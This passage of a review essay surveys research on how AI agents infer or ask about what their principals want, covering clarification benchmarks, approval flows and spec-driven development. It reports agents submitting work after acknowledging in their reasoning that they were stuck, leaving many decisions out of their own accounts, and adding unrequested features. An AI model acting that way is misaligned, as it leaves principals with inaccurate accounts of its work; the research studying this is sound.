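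The conversations are more interesting on that point, although they come from only three researchers, and Wen and colleagues selected cases in which someone had rewritten a question. The researchers added details after reading an answer. Some had probably forgotten to mention a date range. Others may have learned from the answer that the date range mattered. In that case, an agent would have needed to know something the researcher didn't yet know to infer the date range from the start.

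### When a deployed coding agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people and Claude Code, the company's widely used programming agent, behaved in ordinary work in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

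A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were as follows.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
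| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Offering a choice resembles the explanation in the worked example, because the options tell the user what there is to decide. Asking the user to clarify a vague request is closer to a bare question. Claude Code offered choices more than two and a half times as often as it asked for clarification. This is encouraging, though many of the choices may have concerned programming methods that the user had no opinion about. Claude itself classified its reasons for stopping, and Anthropic also warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

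Only 5% of interruptions were to change requirements partway through a task. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, so users interrupted to change requirements in fewer than one turn in 200. This rate is a poor measure of how often users changed their minds, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and they could wait for the agent to finish before typing a new request.

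Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

Brooks recommended something close to this for clients, who were supposed to learn by trying versions. It suits programming, where people can usually restore the previous version of a file. Only 0.8% of the agent actions Anthropic examined on its developer platform appeared to be irreversible. Software made up nearly half of that activity, so the figure may rise as agents do more work like booking patients.

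### Permission and clarification

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, rely more openly on inference. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". According to *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user and learns how they like to work. It can also carry a user's edits from one draft to others. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that dots "find ways to help before you ask".

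Between conversations, OpenAI's Dots agents can review a user's connected apps without asking, but only to read them, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

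In these descriptions, a dot stops mainly to get permission, which is different from clarification. A user who approves a purchase has agreed to the item the agent picked, but may never have thought about what they wanted from it.

The worked example gives a surprisingly good result for this arrangement. Suppose the agent proposes its best guess and the principal approves or rejects it, at a cost of 1. The 60% of principals with a formed view catch any mistake. The other 40% go along with the proposal, which is right 70% of the time:

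0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 − 1 = 7.8

This option does better than the bare question or acting alone, and nearly as well as the explanation. If the burden of tapping "approve" is below 0.8, this option is the best of the four. When people have no view, a sensible default serves them better than a random choice.

But for 40% of proposals, the approval records a decision that the principal never really made, and 12% of proposals are wrong and get approved anyway (0.4 × 0.3). Anyone who later reads the log will see that the principal consented. Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this distinction to robots, and it fits approvals well. A manager who approves 48 bookings without knowing about the overfull days has only formal authority.

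Users can also decide in advance when an agent should stop. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, lets users choose when it checks in and when it needs approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. An earlier product left more of these choices to the agent, which paused for clarification or confirmation "when needed", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Choosing in advance gives users more control, but they have to predict which decisions they will care about. The students in Bond and colleagues' study missed half of their own objectives, so they would probably have failed to predict some of these decisions too.

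According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), dots also follow Custom Rules that users set, and a separate check takes place before they act. The main attraction of dots is that they anticipate what people want, but users can still state some of it in Custom Rules, which are small written requirements.

### What behavior can reveal

The case for inference is strong in everyday work, mainly because it saves the principal's attention. Few people want to write a specification for how to file their email. Suppose an agent makes 100 small decisions a day for someone and guesses right 95% of the time. With the payoffs above, acting on its guesses is worth 950, while asking about each decision is worth 900 and would make the agent unbearable to use.

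Behavior can also reveal a want that the person has failed to act on. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. He surely wanted to be paid, but asking him questions or giving him a template wouldn't have helped, because he wasn't thinking about the invoice. Reynar's company sells a rival kind of assistant, and the story comes from OpenAI's publicity, but it is a believable example of an agent serving a settled want without written requirements.

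People's behavior is sometimes a more accurate guide to what they want than what they say. This was probably true of the students who explained their taste in posters and then picked ones that disappointed them. It may also be true of an experienced receptionist who leaves a gap after certain patients but has never put the rule into words.

It is hard to infer what a principal wants from its behavior because many different wants can explain the same behavior. The clinic took 40 bookings a day for years. An agent could conclude that it valued short waits very highly or that it disliked paying overtime, but perhaps nobody had ever thought about the number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations. A robot learned little if it assumed that people act at random, and it did best if it assumed that they act somewhere between randomly and perfectly.

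Records of past choices don't always help much either. In COPREF, a test of agents that shop for people, purchase history made little difference. A history may show what someone bought but not why, or what they would have bought if a better option had been in stock.

A good test of agents that learn from memory and edits would score unfamiliar trade-offs separately, because the construction view predicts lasting errors there. OpenAI's examples of what dots can do mostly involve familiar aims, such as claiming a refund when a new television drops in price by $300. In a less simple example, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. The volunteers have their own preferences, which the organizer's records may not contain.

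Inference could also help with disagreements if the agent estimated each party's preferences separately instead of averaging them. Suppose the clinic's finance department would give up 5 visits to avoid an overfull day and nursing would give up 10. Both figures are below 12.8, so both departments should prefer 48 bookings to 45 and don't need to meet. If the figures are 5 and 25, finance should still prefer 48 but nursing should prefer 45. The agent could then ask both departments to choose between 45 and 48, show them the 600 visits and the 47 overfull days, and leave the schedule at 40 until they answered.

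## Agents that ask before acting

An agent can't infer what the principal wants if nothing in the principal's records indicates it, so at some point the agent has to ask. The rule for when a question is worth the principal's time assumes that the agent knows which question to ask and that the principal can answer it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in software.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had language models interview people about their preferences through free-form questions and answers. These interviews were sometimes more accurate and less work for people than writing a prompt or labelling examples. The paper left software design, with its many constraints and edge cases, to later research.

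### A hundred freelance jobs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built a test from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work whose researchers co-wrote the paper. They chose 100 commissions for new software, each with total payments of at least $4,000. Every task follows the same steps:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder with some of the client's files and data.
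2. It inspects the files and puts as many questions as it likes to a simulated client. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and answers from the complete requirements. A second instance of Luna checks each reply before the agent sees it.
3. When the agent decides that it has asked enough, the conversation ends and two separate runs begin from the same transcript.
4. In one run the agent builds the software without further help. It passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test.
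5. In the other run the agent answers questions about what the client wants, 512 of them across the 100 tasks, and Luna marks the answers.

The two runs have to be separate because a test question can reveal a requirement. For example, an agent learns that there is a refund rule when it is asked which cancellations qualify for a refund.

The nine models tested passed between 39% and 67% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first and also scored highest on understanding the client, at 87.5%. Models with higher understanding scores generally built more. To measure what the questions contributed, Li and colleagues ran two inexpensive models under three conditions.

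| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks passed with no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Tasks passed after asking | 49% | 39% |
| Tasks passed with complete requirements | 75% | 71% |
| Understanding score with no questions | 41% | 35% |
| Understanding score after asking | 72% | 73% |
| Understanding score with complete requirements | 93% | 96% |

Asking closed well over half of the gap for Luna and about half for Flash:

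(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 62%

(39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 52%

The 6% understates how well the agent guessed. Without asking anything, Luna met 38% of the individual requirements, but each task has about five and the agent had to meet them all. The acceptance tests also depend on details such as how to start the program and what form its output takes, which the agent could only partly learn from the files. A human client might not care whether a button is labeled "export" or "save", but an automatic test fails if it can't find the expected label. So some of the 94 failures probably came from wrong guesses about how the researchers would run the program, which matter less than wrong guesses about what the client wanted.

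Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, because the software was hard to build. Roughly half of the 51 tasks it failed after asking questions would probably have failed whatever the client had told it. It failed the rest because it stopped asking too early. Agents could ask any number of questions, but the typical conversation ended with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully stated, depending on the model. Agents also misunderstood some requirements they had been told in full, giving wrong answers on 3% to 6% of them.

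### Before the work or during it

When Li and colleagues also let Luna and Flash keep asking questions while writing code, Luna passed 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused assumptions they had dropped with what the client told them later. A stronger model might keep better track, but they didn't try one.

Another test seems to show the opposite. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of these gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database looks clear until the agent finds that nothing in the database defines "quick". When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the written requests for the database tasks, it asked about 11% of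 the gaps. When it could also open the database, it asked about 61%.

The results are compatible, because the agents in SWE-Clar could read the client's files before they finished asking. The best order seems to be to read the files, ask questions and then build. At the clinic, the agent should read the attendance records before it questions the manager, because it has no reason to ask about overfull days until it has worked out how much the number of arrivals varies.

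The agents in HiL-Bench did badly even when they could ask for missing information. Opus 4.6 passed 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. When models had to ask, none passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks. The scoring is harsh, since a single missed gap fails the task. OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed but carried on anyway. In 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted the work.

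They also trained a smaller model with a reward for each question about missing information and a penalty for each irrelevant one. After training, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so agents can probably learn a general habit of noticing missing information.

### Missed questions and wasted ones

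In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. One of their examples of an ambiguous request is "Output the square of A + B". If A is 2 and B is 3, the answer is 25 if the sum is squared, or 7 if only A is squared.

The problems lacked 1.65 details on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, though many weren't about the missing details. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. More reasoning didn't help. Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions when it could think for longer. Models were good at noticing a missing unit or number of decimal places but bad at noticing a missing rule for comparing or ranking things. This is worrying for principals, because these rules often express what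 somebody values.

These are models from 2025. A later paper, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave the same problems to newer ones, along with some problems that had nothing missing. It compared several ways of deciding what to ask, including these three:

- The model decides for itself.
- An older method called ClarifyGPT has the model write several programs from the same request, and asks a question when they behave differently.
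- The CONTRA method thinks of a question and two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the programs written for one answer consistently behave differently from those written for the other.

| | Useful questions, GPT-5.5 | Gaps found, GPT-5.5 | Useful questions, GPT-5-mini | Gaps found, GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
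| Model decides | 59% | 15% | 21% | 14% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20% | 29% | 14% | 37% |
| CONTRA | 50% | 37% | 36% | 35% |

On its own, GPT-5.5 asked sensible questions but missed 85% of the gaps. ClarifyGPT found more of them, but four in five of its questions were wasted, partly because a bug in one program can also make programs behave differently. CONTRA does better on balance, though it still misses most of the gaps. Its filter also can't separate the questions a principal cares about from the ones they don't. "45 or 48 bookings?" would pass because the answer changes the schedule, but so would "Should reminders go out at 9:00 or 9:05?"

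Better questions hardly improved the code. GPT-5.5 solved 62.5% of the incomplete problems when it chose its own questions and 64.6% with CONTRA. These are public contest problems with familiar conventions, so a strong model can probably guess many of the missing details, as the transmission view would predict. A rule that a single clinic made up would be much harder to guess.

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, but that has a cost. Trinh and colleagues' score for asking combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were useful, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has found 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions were useful:

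2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / (0.80 + 0.08) = 14.5%

Too many questions can also make the result worse. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied reports of software faults with some of the details removed. Results often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew, because irrelevant replies cluttered the information the agent worked from. A typical user also couldn't answer some of the questions, such as what state an internal component was in. They trained a small model to ask only about things that matter and that users are likely to know. It led to as many successful repairs as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per report instead of 5.1.

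None of these studies measured how much the questions try a person's patience, because they used simulated users, which don't get tired. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counts the turns an agent needs, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. That seems right, but the count doesn't show how much effort each answer takes. A manager can answer "What time do you close?" immediately but may need a meeting to answer "How many overfull days a year can you accept?"

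### Research agents that do not notice the gap

Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and measured how far the answers then missed the point. They also recorded whether each agent asked the user about the gap, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table gives the results for ResearchQA, the largest of their three sets of questions, with every kind of detail removed at once.

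| | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

One question concerned an inhaled drug for controlling bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question omitted the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A surgeon would notice the difference immediately, but someone who forgot to mention the tonsillectomy because they had been reading only about that might take a few pages to notice.

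These results give little support to OpenAI's advice that a model should make reasonable assumptions, state them and carry on. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, since agents are more likely to notice a gap when the question is very vague. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a reader who sees "assuming you mean lung bleeding" can correct it in seconds. They probably undervalue asking as well, because a reply that only asks a question covers none of the points on the marking scheme.

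Coding agents have similar trouble when they have nobody to ask. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 163 real requests for changes to existing software, which left an average of 4.5 important points unstated. The agents completed 31.5% of the requests. The main problem was failure to work out the unstated requirements, which occurred in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs.

### People who cannot answer yet

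Even an agent that asks perfect questions would still fail if its principal doesn't have the answers. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. They can give a size and a budget, but asking what lug depth they want is useless because they have never heard of it. Lug depth is the depth of the tread, which affects what ground they can safely walk on.

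COPREF, their model of such a person, groups a product's features by what the person needs before forming a preference. The names of the groups come from economics.

| Kind of feature | What the person needs | Example | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Nothing more | Price | Ask |
| Experience | To see some options | Whether a hood should detach | Show examples |
| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain |

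The person starts with views on only a few of the relevant features and forms more during the conversation. A question can add a view only on a search feature. An example can add a view on an experience feature if the agent mentions that feature when describing the example, and an explanation can add a view on a credence feature. At the end, the person chooses among the agent's recommendations using only the features they have formed a view on. Most other tests assume that the person has a view on every relevant feature from the start, so the best strategy in those tests is to ask a lot of questions.

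The clinic's manager can state the opening hours at once, but will find it easier to judge how crowded the waiting room should be allowed to get after looking at a few actual days. The manager may also need an explanation of how much daily arrivals vary before forming an opinion about overfull days.

Saracay and colleagues tested their model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. The researchers asked about ten features, one at a time, and participants could answer or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for examples for some features and explanations for others. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that was of the same kind for everybody, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of what needs explaining.

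This is good evidence that people often can't answer a plain question about what they want, but weaker evidence that the help gave them a real preference. The researchers counted any written reply as a preference, and some participants may have written something only because they were asked again. Nobody checked whether they would have said the same a week later. Ariely and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the examples could have shaped the answers.

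### Shopping agents that never explain

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a test in which agents help simulated shoppers who follow the COPREF model. The test has 100 shoppers each for clothing, films and books, based on real customers' records. The agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns. It searches the catalog and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The right answer is the last item the real customer bought or rated highly.

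Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all their preferences from the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations first. The best result for any model in any catalog was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothing.

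GPT-4.1 mini, a small and old model, had the highest average success rate, at 36%. It used all five turns and uncovered more of the shoppers' preferences than any other model. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and focused on searching instead, which didn't help much when it was unclear what to search for. A fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

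All five models asked questions and showed examples, but the median number of explanations was zero for each. Their instructions included a summary of the theory, which suggested that explanations might help.

Most of the features the agents failed to bring out could have been covered by a well-described example, without an explanation. In the average clothing case, only 9 of the 37 relevant features needed an explanation, so an agent that never explained anything could still have brought out about 75% of a shopper's preferences. By the same calculation, it could have brought out 90% for films and 85% for books. The best results were 54% for clothing, 40% for films and 38% for books. The agents showed sweaters but described them by repeating what the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalog, GPT-4.1 mini's success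 rate rose from 36% to 46%.

Some details of the study are artificial. The researchers used past purchases to infer which features each shopper could state a preference about immediately, and by this method all 100 book buyers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about the author. But most readers can name an author they like. A real shopper would also tire of reading complete descriptions of every sweater long before learning much from them. The general finding is still believable because it matches the agents' behavior in the conversations, where they collected preferences but did little to help anyone form one.

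### Clients who already know the answer

SWE-Clar and COSHOP both fix the right answer before the conversation begins. In SWE-Clar, the simulated client has the complete requirements from the start, though the real clients did not always have them. When a real client had changed a requirement during the job, Li and colleagues used the last version the client confirmed. About 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the recorded conversation. The client may have forgotten some of these, and others may have occurred to the client on seeing an early version, as Brooks would have expected. The test treats both kinds as known from the start. Li and colleagues also left out design work that is hard to judge objectively, which is where people depend most on seeing versions.

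COPREF comes closer to the construction view, and Saracay and colleagues cite Fischhoff's argument that people work out unfamiliar preferences when someone asks. But in their model, the shopper's preferred features are fixed as the target item's, and conversation only makes the shopper aware of them. That is nearer to Plott's idea that people discover preferences they already hold. A COPREF shopper can't decide to buy a coat after seeing three sweaters, and two shoppers can't argue about a shared budget and settle on something neither had wanted.

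Other tests make the same assumption more explicitly. The instructions in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tell the simulated user, "You know what you meant". Some of the simulated developers in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* have a "Mind Changer" personality, but they too answer from a fixed document. Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if it had a single unambiguous answer. The tests are built this way because nobody can mark an agent against a want that doesn't exist yet. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that an agent can get information out of someone who has it.

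Simulated clients are also more helpful than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) contrasts a simulated customer, who gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, with a typical real one, who wants help with "a return under Sarah". In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns and human users in 9.8%. Real clients misremember things and nobody checks their answers first, but SWE-Clar's simulated client had a supervisor that checked its replies. Going by the paper's percentages, the supervisor sent back about 300 wrong replies, most of which were corrected before the agent saw them.

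These differences suggest that asking helps less in practice than the rise from 6% to 49% implies. But one difference suggests the opposite. SWE-Clar's client had instructions not to volunteer the full specification, whereas a worried human client may well mention what matters most without being asked.

### What a question-and-answer session can replace

A question-and-answer session is most useful for informing the agent. It can bring out facts that the principal knows but forgot to mention, with much less effort than writing a specification. In SWE-Clar, it provided somewhat more than half the benefit of complete requirements, and agents that ask better questions should narrow the gap.

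Asking can also replace much of the record, because a transcript shows what the principal said, in which words and in reply to what. But the transcript leaves out everything the agent decided without asking, and agents are poor at reporting these decisions afterward. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that reviews an agent's finished code for them. On 40 small programming tasks, it listed 262 such decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account. In one case, a developer asked for support for the Brotli compression format, and the agent also added a second format that nobody had requested. Attaching a list like this to the transcript would give the clinic's next manager most of what a good specification records.

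A session with an agent could help a principal notice what they have overlooked better than a blank page could. The agent can warn the principal that they have probably missed half of their aims, which worked on Bond and colleagues' students, and it can add examples and explanations when the principal is stuck. At present, agents mostly collect facts. They also choose the topics, so a principal who only answers questions may never get to an aim that the agent didn't think of. The principal would reduce that risk by writing a short list of aims before the session.

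What the agent asks determines whether a session provides a standard for judging the result. If it asks how many overfull days a year are acceptable and the manager says twelve, the clinic has an acceptance criterion set before the results, and it works as well in a chat log as in a document. Few of the questions in these tests are of that kind. In SWE-Clar, the researchers and a language model wrote the acceptance tests, and the agent never had to agree on one with the client. The conversation could even make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) investigates whether answering an assistant's questions makes people feel that it has understood them, which might change how critically they read its output.

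Interviewing one person can't settle a disagreement between two. Every test described here has a single client with one set of requirements. If the clinic's agent interviews only the manager, the manager's answer becomes the clinic's policy, and the nurses find out when the waiting room fills up. The agent could interview finance and nursing separately, learn what each can accept and point out that three extra slots would satisfy both. Finance and nursing would still have to agree with each other to pay for the slots.

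## When the agent drafts the specification

A question-and-answer session leaves the principal with a transcript. In spec-driven development, the agent goes further and turns what it has learned into a specification before it writes any code, and the principal has the job of reading it. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found people using the term for three practices:

- In spec-first work, someone writes a specification for the task at hand and may throw it away afterward.
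- In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the specification and revises it when the feature changes.
- In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification and never touch the code.

Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first, meaning that the specification is written before the code. The makers of these approaches often did not say what should happen to the specification afterward, which matters to anyone who wants to keep it as a record.

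### What the tools prescribe

Three widely used tools are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. Kiro was the simplest of those that Böckeler tried. It takes the user through three documents:

1. The requirements are short "user stories", each with acceptance criteria in the form "given, when, then".
2. The design explains how to build the feature.
3. The task list breaks the design into steps for the agent.

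Suppose the clinic commissions booking software this way. One criterion might read, "Given a day with 45 bookings, when another patient asks for an appointment, then the system offers a different day." This format makes a missing number easy to notice, because the sentence makes no sense without one, but the agent can fill in the number as easily as the clinic can.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the tools' instructions.

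| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a specification covers | One change | One feature | One change, which the tool later merges into a lasting description of each part of the system |
| Where design detail belongs | A separate plan | A separate design file | A separate design file |
| When a person approves | The user starts each step | Between phases | No approval required |
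| What happens afterward | The team decides | The user keeps it current | The tool keeps both the lasting description and the old changes |
| How to check the code against it | On request | Optional tests derived from the requirements | On request |

The principal's main role is to review. Böckeler quotes GitHub's advice to Spec Kit users to verify the documents and to "reflect and refine" at each phase. How much the principal gets from the process therefore depends on how closely they read the documents.

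### Who writes the specifications and who reads them

To see what people do in practice, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners. Eight had built and released a spec-driven tool, and the other 13 were users. The researchers also analyzed 99 Reddit posts and comments and examined 266 GitHub repositories, each holding a project's files and the history of changes to them. They kept only fairly popular projects with at least ten recorded changes to their specifications, which excluded most homework and brief experiments.

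Nearly all of the interviewees gave an agent the aim, had it draft the specification, and corrected the result. Three people described writing specifications themselves, mainly for the most uncertain work. On the construction view, writing should help most with that kind of work.

The paper lists how 19 of the interviewees reviewed the drafts.

| | Read them in full | Read them in part | Left review mainly to agents |
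| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool makers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool users | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Ten of the 13 users did not fully read the specifications meant to state what they wanted. Those who did typically worked in organizations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together, so the workplace may matter more than the tool. The users were volunteers interested in the subject, and ordinary users may well read less.

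The repositories contain little evidence that anyone besides the author read the specifications. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person had ever changed a specification. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments on specific lines of specifications. Only 112 of the human comments started a new thread, and these came from 31 repositories.

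Teams may have discussed these documents in meetings or chats that GitHub, which records who saved a file, does not capture. Popular open-source projects also often depend on one or two people who have nobody to disagree with. OpenSpec, which produced 78% of the files, requires no approval. Still, if finance and nursing at the clinic inherited a file with one author and no comments, they could not tell whether anyone had agreed to its contents.

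Three interviewees did report that developers and other staff understood each other better. All three worked in organizations where specifications passed between the two groups. One quoted a product owner's reaction: "Now I see what my developers are doing." *Engineering the Frontier Firm* (Orint and Hirning, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, in Microsoft's own IT department, the method gets everyone on board early and brings out edge cases. Its evidence is engineers' opinions, and Microsoft owns GitHub, so this is a company's account of its own product category. Most of the tool makers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described collaboration as a purpose of specifications but had not observed it as a result.

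Design detail in a specification may put off readers outside the development team. Under Spec Kit's and OpenSpec's instructions, such detail should stay out of the specification, yet an estimated 77.6% of specifications contain it, based on a language model's classification of a sample of 1,000 documents. Three quarters of those specifications named particular functions, files, data structures or software versions. A nurse can check a rule about when to offer a different day, but probably not one about a database table. Such details also go out of date whenever someone reorganizes the code, even if the requirements haven't changed.

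### When one agent writes the tests as well

Most of the interviewees checked the finished code mainly by running tests that agents had written. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a single agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three. If the clinic's agent takes "full" to mean 48 bookings, it puts 48 in the specification, programs a limit of 48 and tests that the program stops at 48. Every test passes, even if the clinic meant something else. The clinic has an acceptance criterion, in that a statement decides whether the work passes, but the agent wrote both the statement and the work.

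Eleven of the 21 people controlled the criteria themselves, by setting them, defining the tests or reviewing what the agent wrote. By the paper's list, 2 of these 11 described verification as difficult or unsolved, compared with 6 of the other 10. With so few people, the difference could be chance. It could also arise because people whose systems are easy to check find criteria easier to write. The difference still fits the argument that a principal should save their attention for the conditions of acceptance.

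A specification can also stop matching the software. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which sessions expire after 30 minutes in the specification but after 60 in the program. Either the agent ignored the specification, or somebody later decided on 60 and forgot to update the document. An automatic check can detect the mismatch but can't determine which number is right. Only a person who knows what the organization wants can do that, and there may be no such person if an agent chose the 30 minutes.

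### The specification that the agent never sees

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this benefit from improvements in the models over the same period. On Reddit, a team that had compared working with and without specifications for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and took about twice as long. This is one team's account, posted without its data, but few other users seem to have made the comparison.

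Nine interviewees described a different benefit: a clearer idea of what they wanted. Four got it from stating their aims. The other five noticed gaps in their own thinking when they saw the agent's draft, and one of them reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" Only one of the five read specifications in full, so a partial reading may be enough to reveal an undecided question if it happens to cover the relevant part.

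Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that much of the gain over unplanned prompting comes from the developer stating goals before handing over the work, and less from the agent having the document. If so, any routine that makes people plan first should work about as well. They propose a test with three conditions on the same tasks:

- The developer writes a specification and gives it to the agent.
- The developer writes a specification, but the agent never sees it.
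- The developer writes no specification.

Suppose the resulting programs meet 70%, 55% and 40% of their requirements. The total gain from specifying would then divide into two parts:

70 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (70 − 55)

The first 15 points would come from the developer's thinking and the second 15 from informing the agent. Onagh and Nayebi did not make this comparison when they tested their templates. If all of the gain came from informing the agent, the transmission view would describe well what specifications do for software.

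The conjecture can't be the whole explanation. In *SpecFirst*, agents working without human help did better when one of them wrote a specification first, and that gain must have come from something other than a developer's clearer goals. It is also hard to keep the specification from the agent. A developer who has just written a page of requirements will repeat some of it in the prompt, so the first part of the gain would reflect what the agent was told as well as the developer's thinking. Researchers could reduce this problem by having every developer write the opening prompt before learning which condition they are in. The specification could then help only through the developer's later corrections and judgment of the result.

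A fourth condition, in which the agent writes the specification and the developer reads and approves it, would be even more useful to a principal deciding whether to let an agent draft. If it did as well as the first condition, reading would be a good substitute for writing. The researchers would also need to ask participants some weeks later whether they still wanted what they had specified, because a fixed set of requirements can't show that someone has discovered a better one.

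### Eighteen pairs of students and 100,000 lines

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a university course in which 18 pairs of students each had to build a working application with agents. The students chose what to build, so they were to some extent their own principals, unlike the participants in most experiments. They had to write dated specifications before the code, record their prompts and label each saved change with the agent that produced it. Afterward, 33 of the 36 students answered a survey.

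The repositories held 277 specifications. Agents committed 69% of them, meaning the change that added the file carried an agent's label. Students declared three files (1%) as handwritten, and the other 30% had no declared origin. Some of those also came from agents, so 69% is a minimum. Students often gave the agent little detail. One prompt amounted to "you can write the spec", and another used 66 words to request specifications for every part of an application.

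Only 33% of the students agreed that the specification was truly theirs, though 48% agreed that it described the system they had wanted. So at least five students must have thought it described what they wanted without feeling that it was theirs. An agent may have put into words what they already wanted, as the transmission view suggests. Or they may have read the draft, liked it and come to think they had wanted it all along.

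The students' answers don't establish that the agents' drafting caused the low figure. The correlation between the share of a team's specifications that agents drafted and its members' sense of owning the specification and application was only −0.13. With 33 students, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.22. Students who had read more of the agent's code tended to report more ownership, with a correlation of 0.36. Reading the code may have increased their sense of ownership, or students who cared more about the project may have read more of it.

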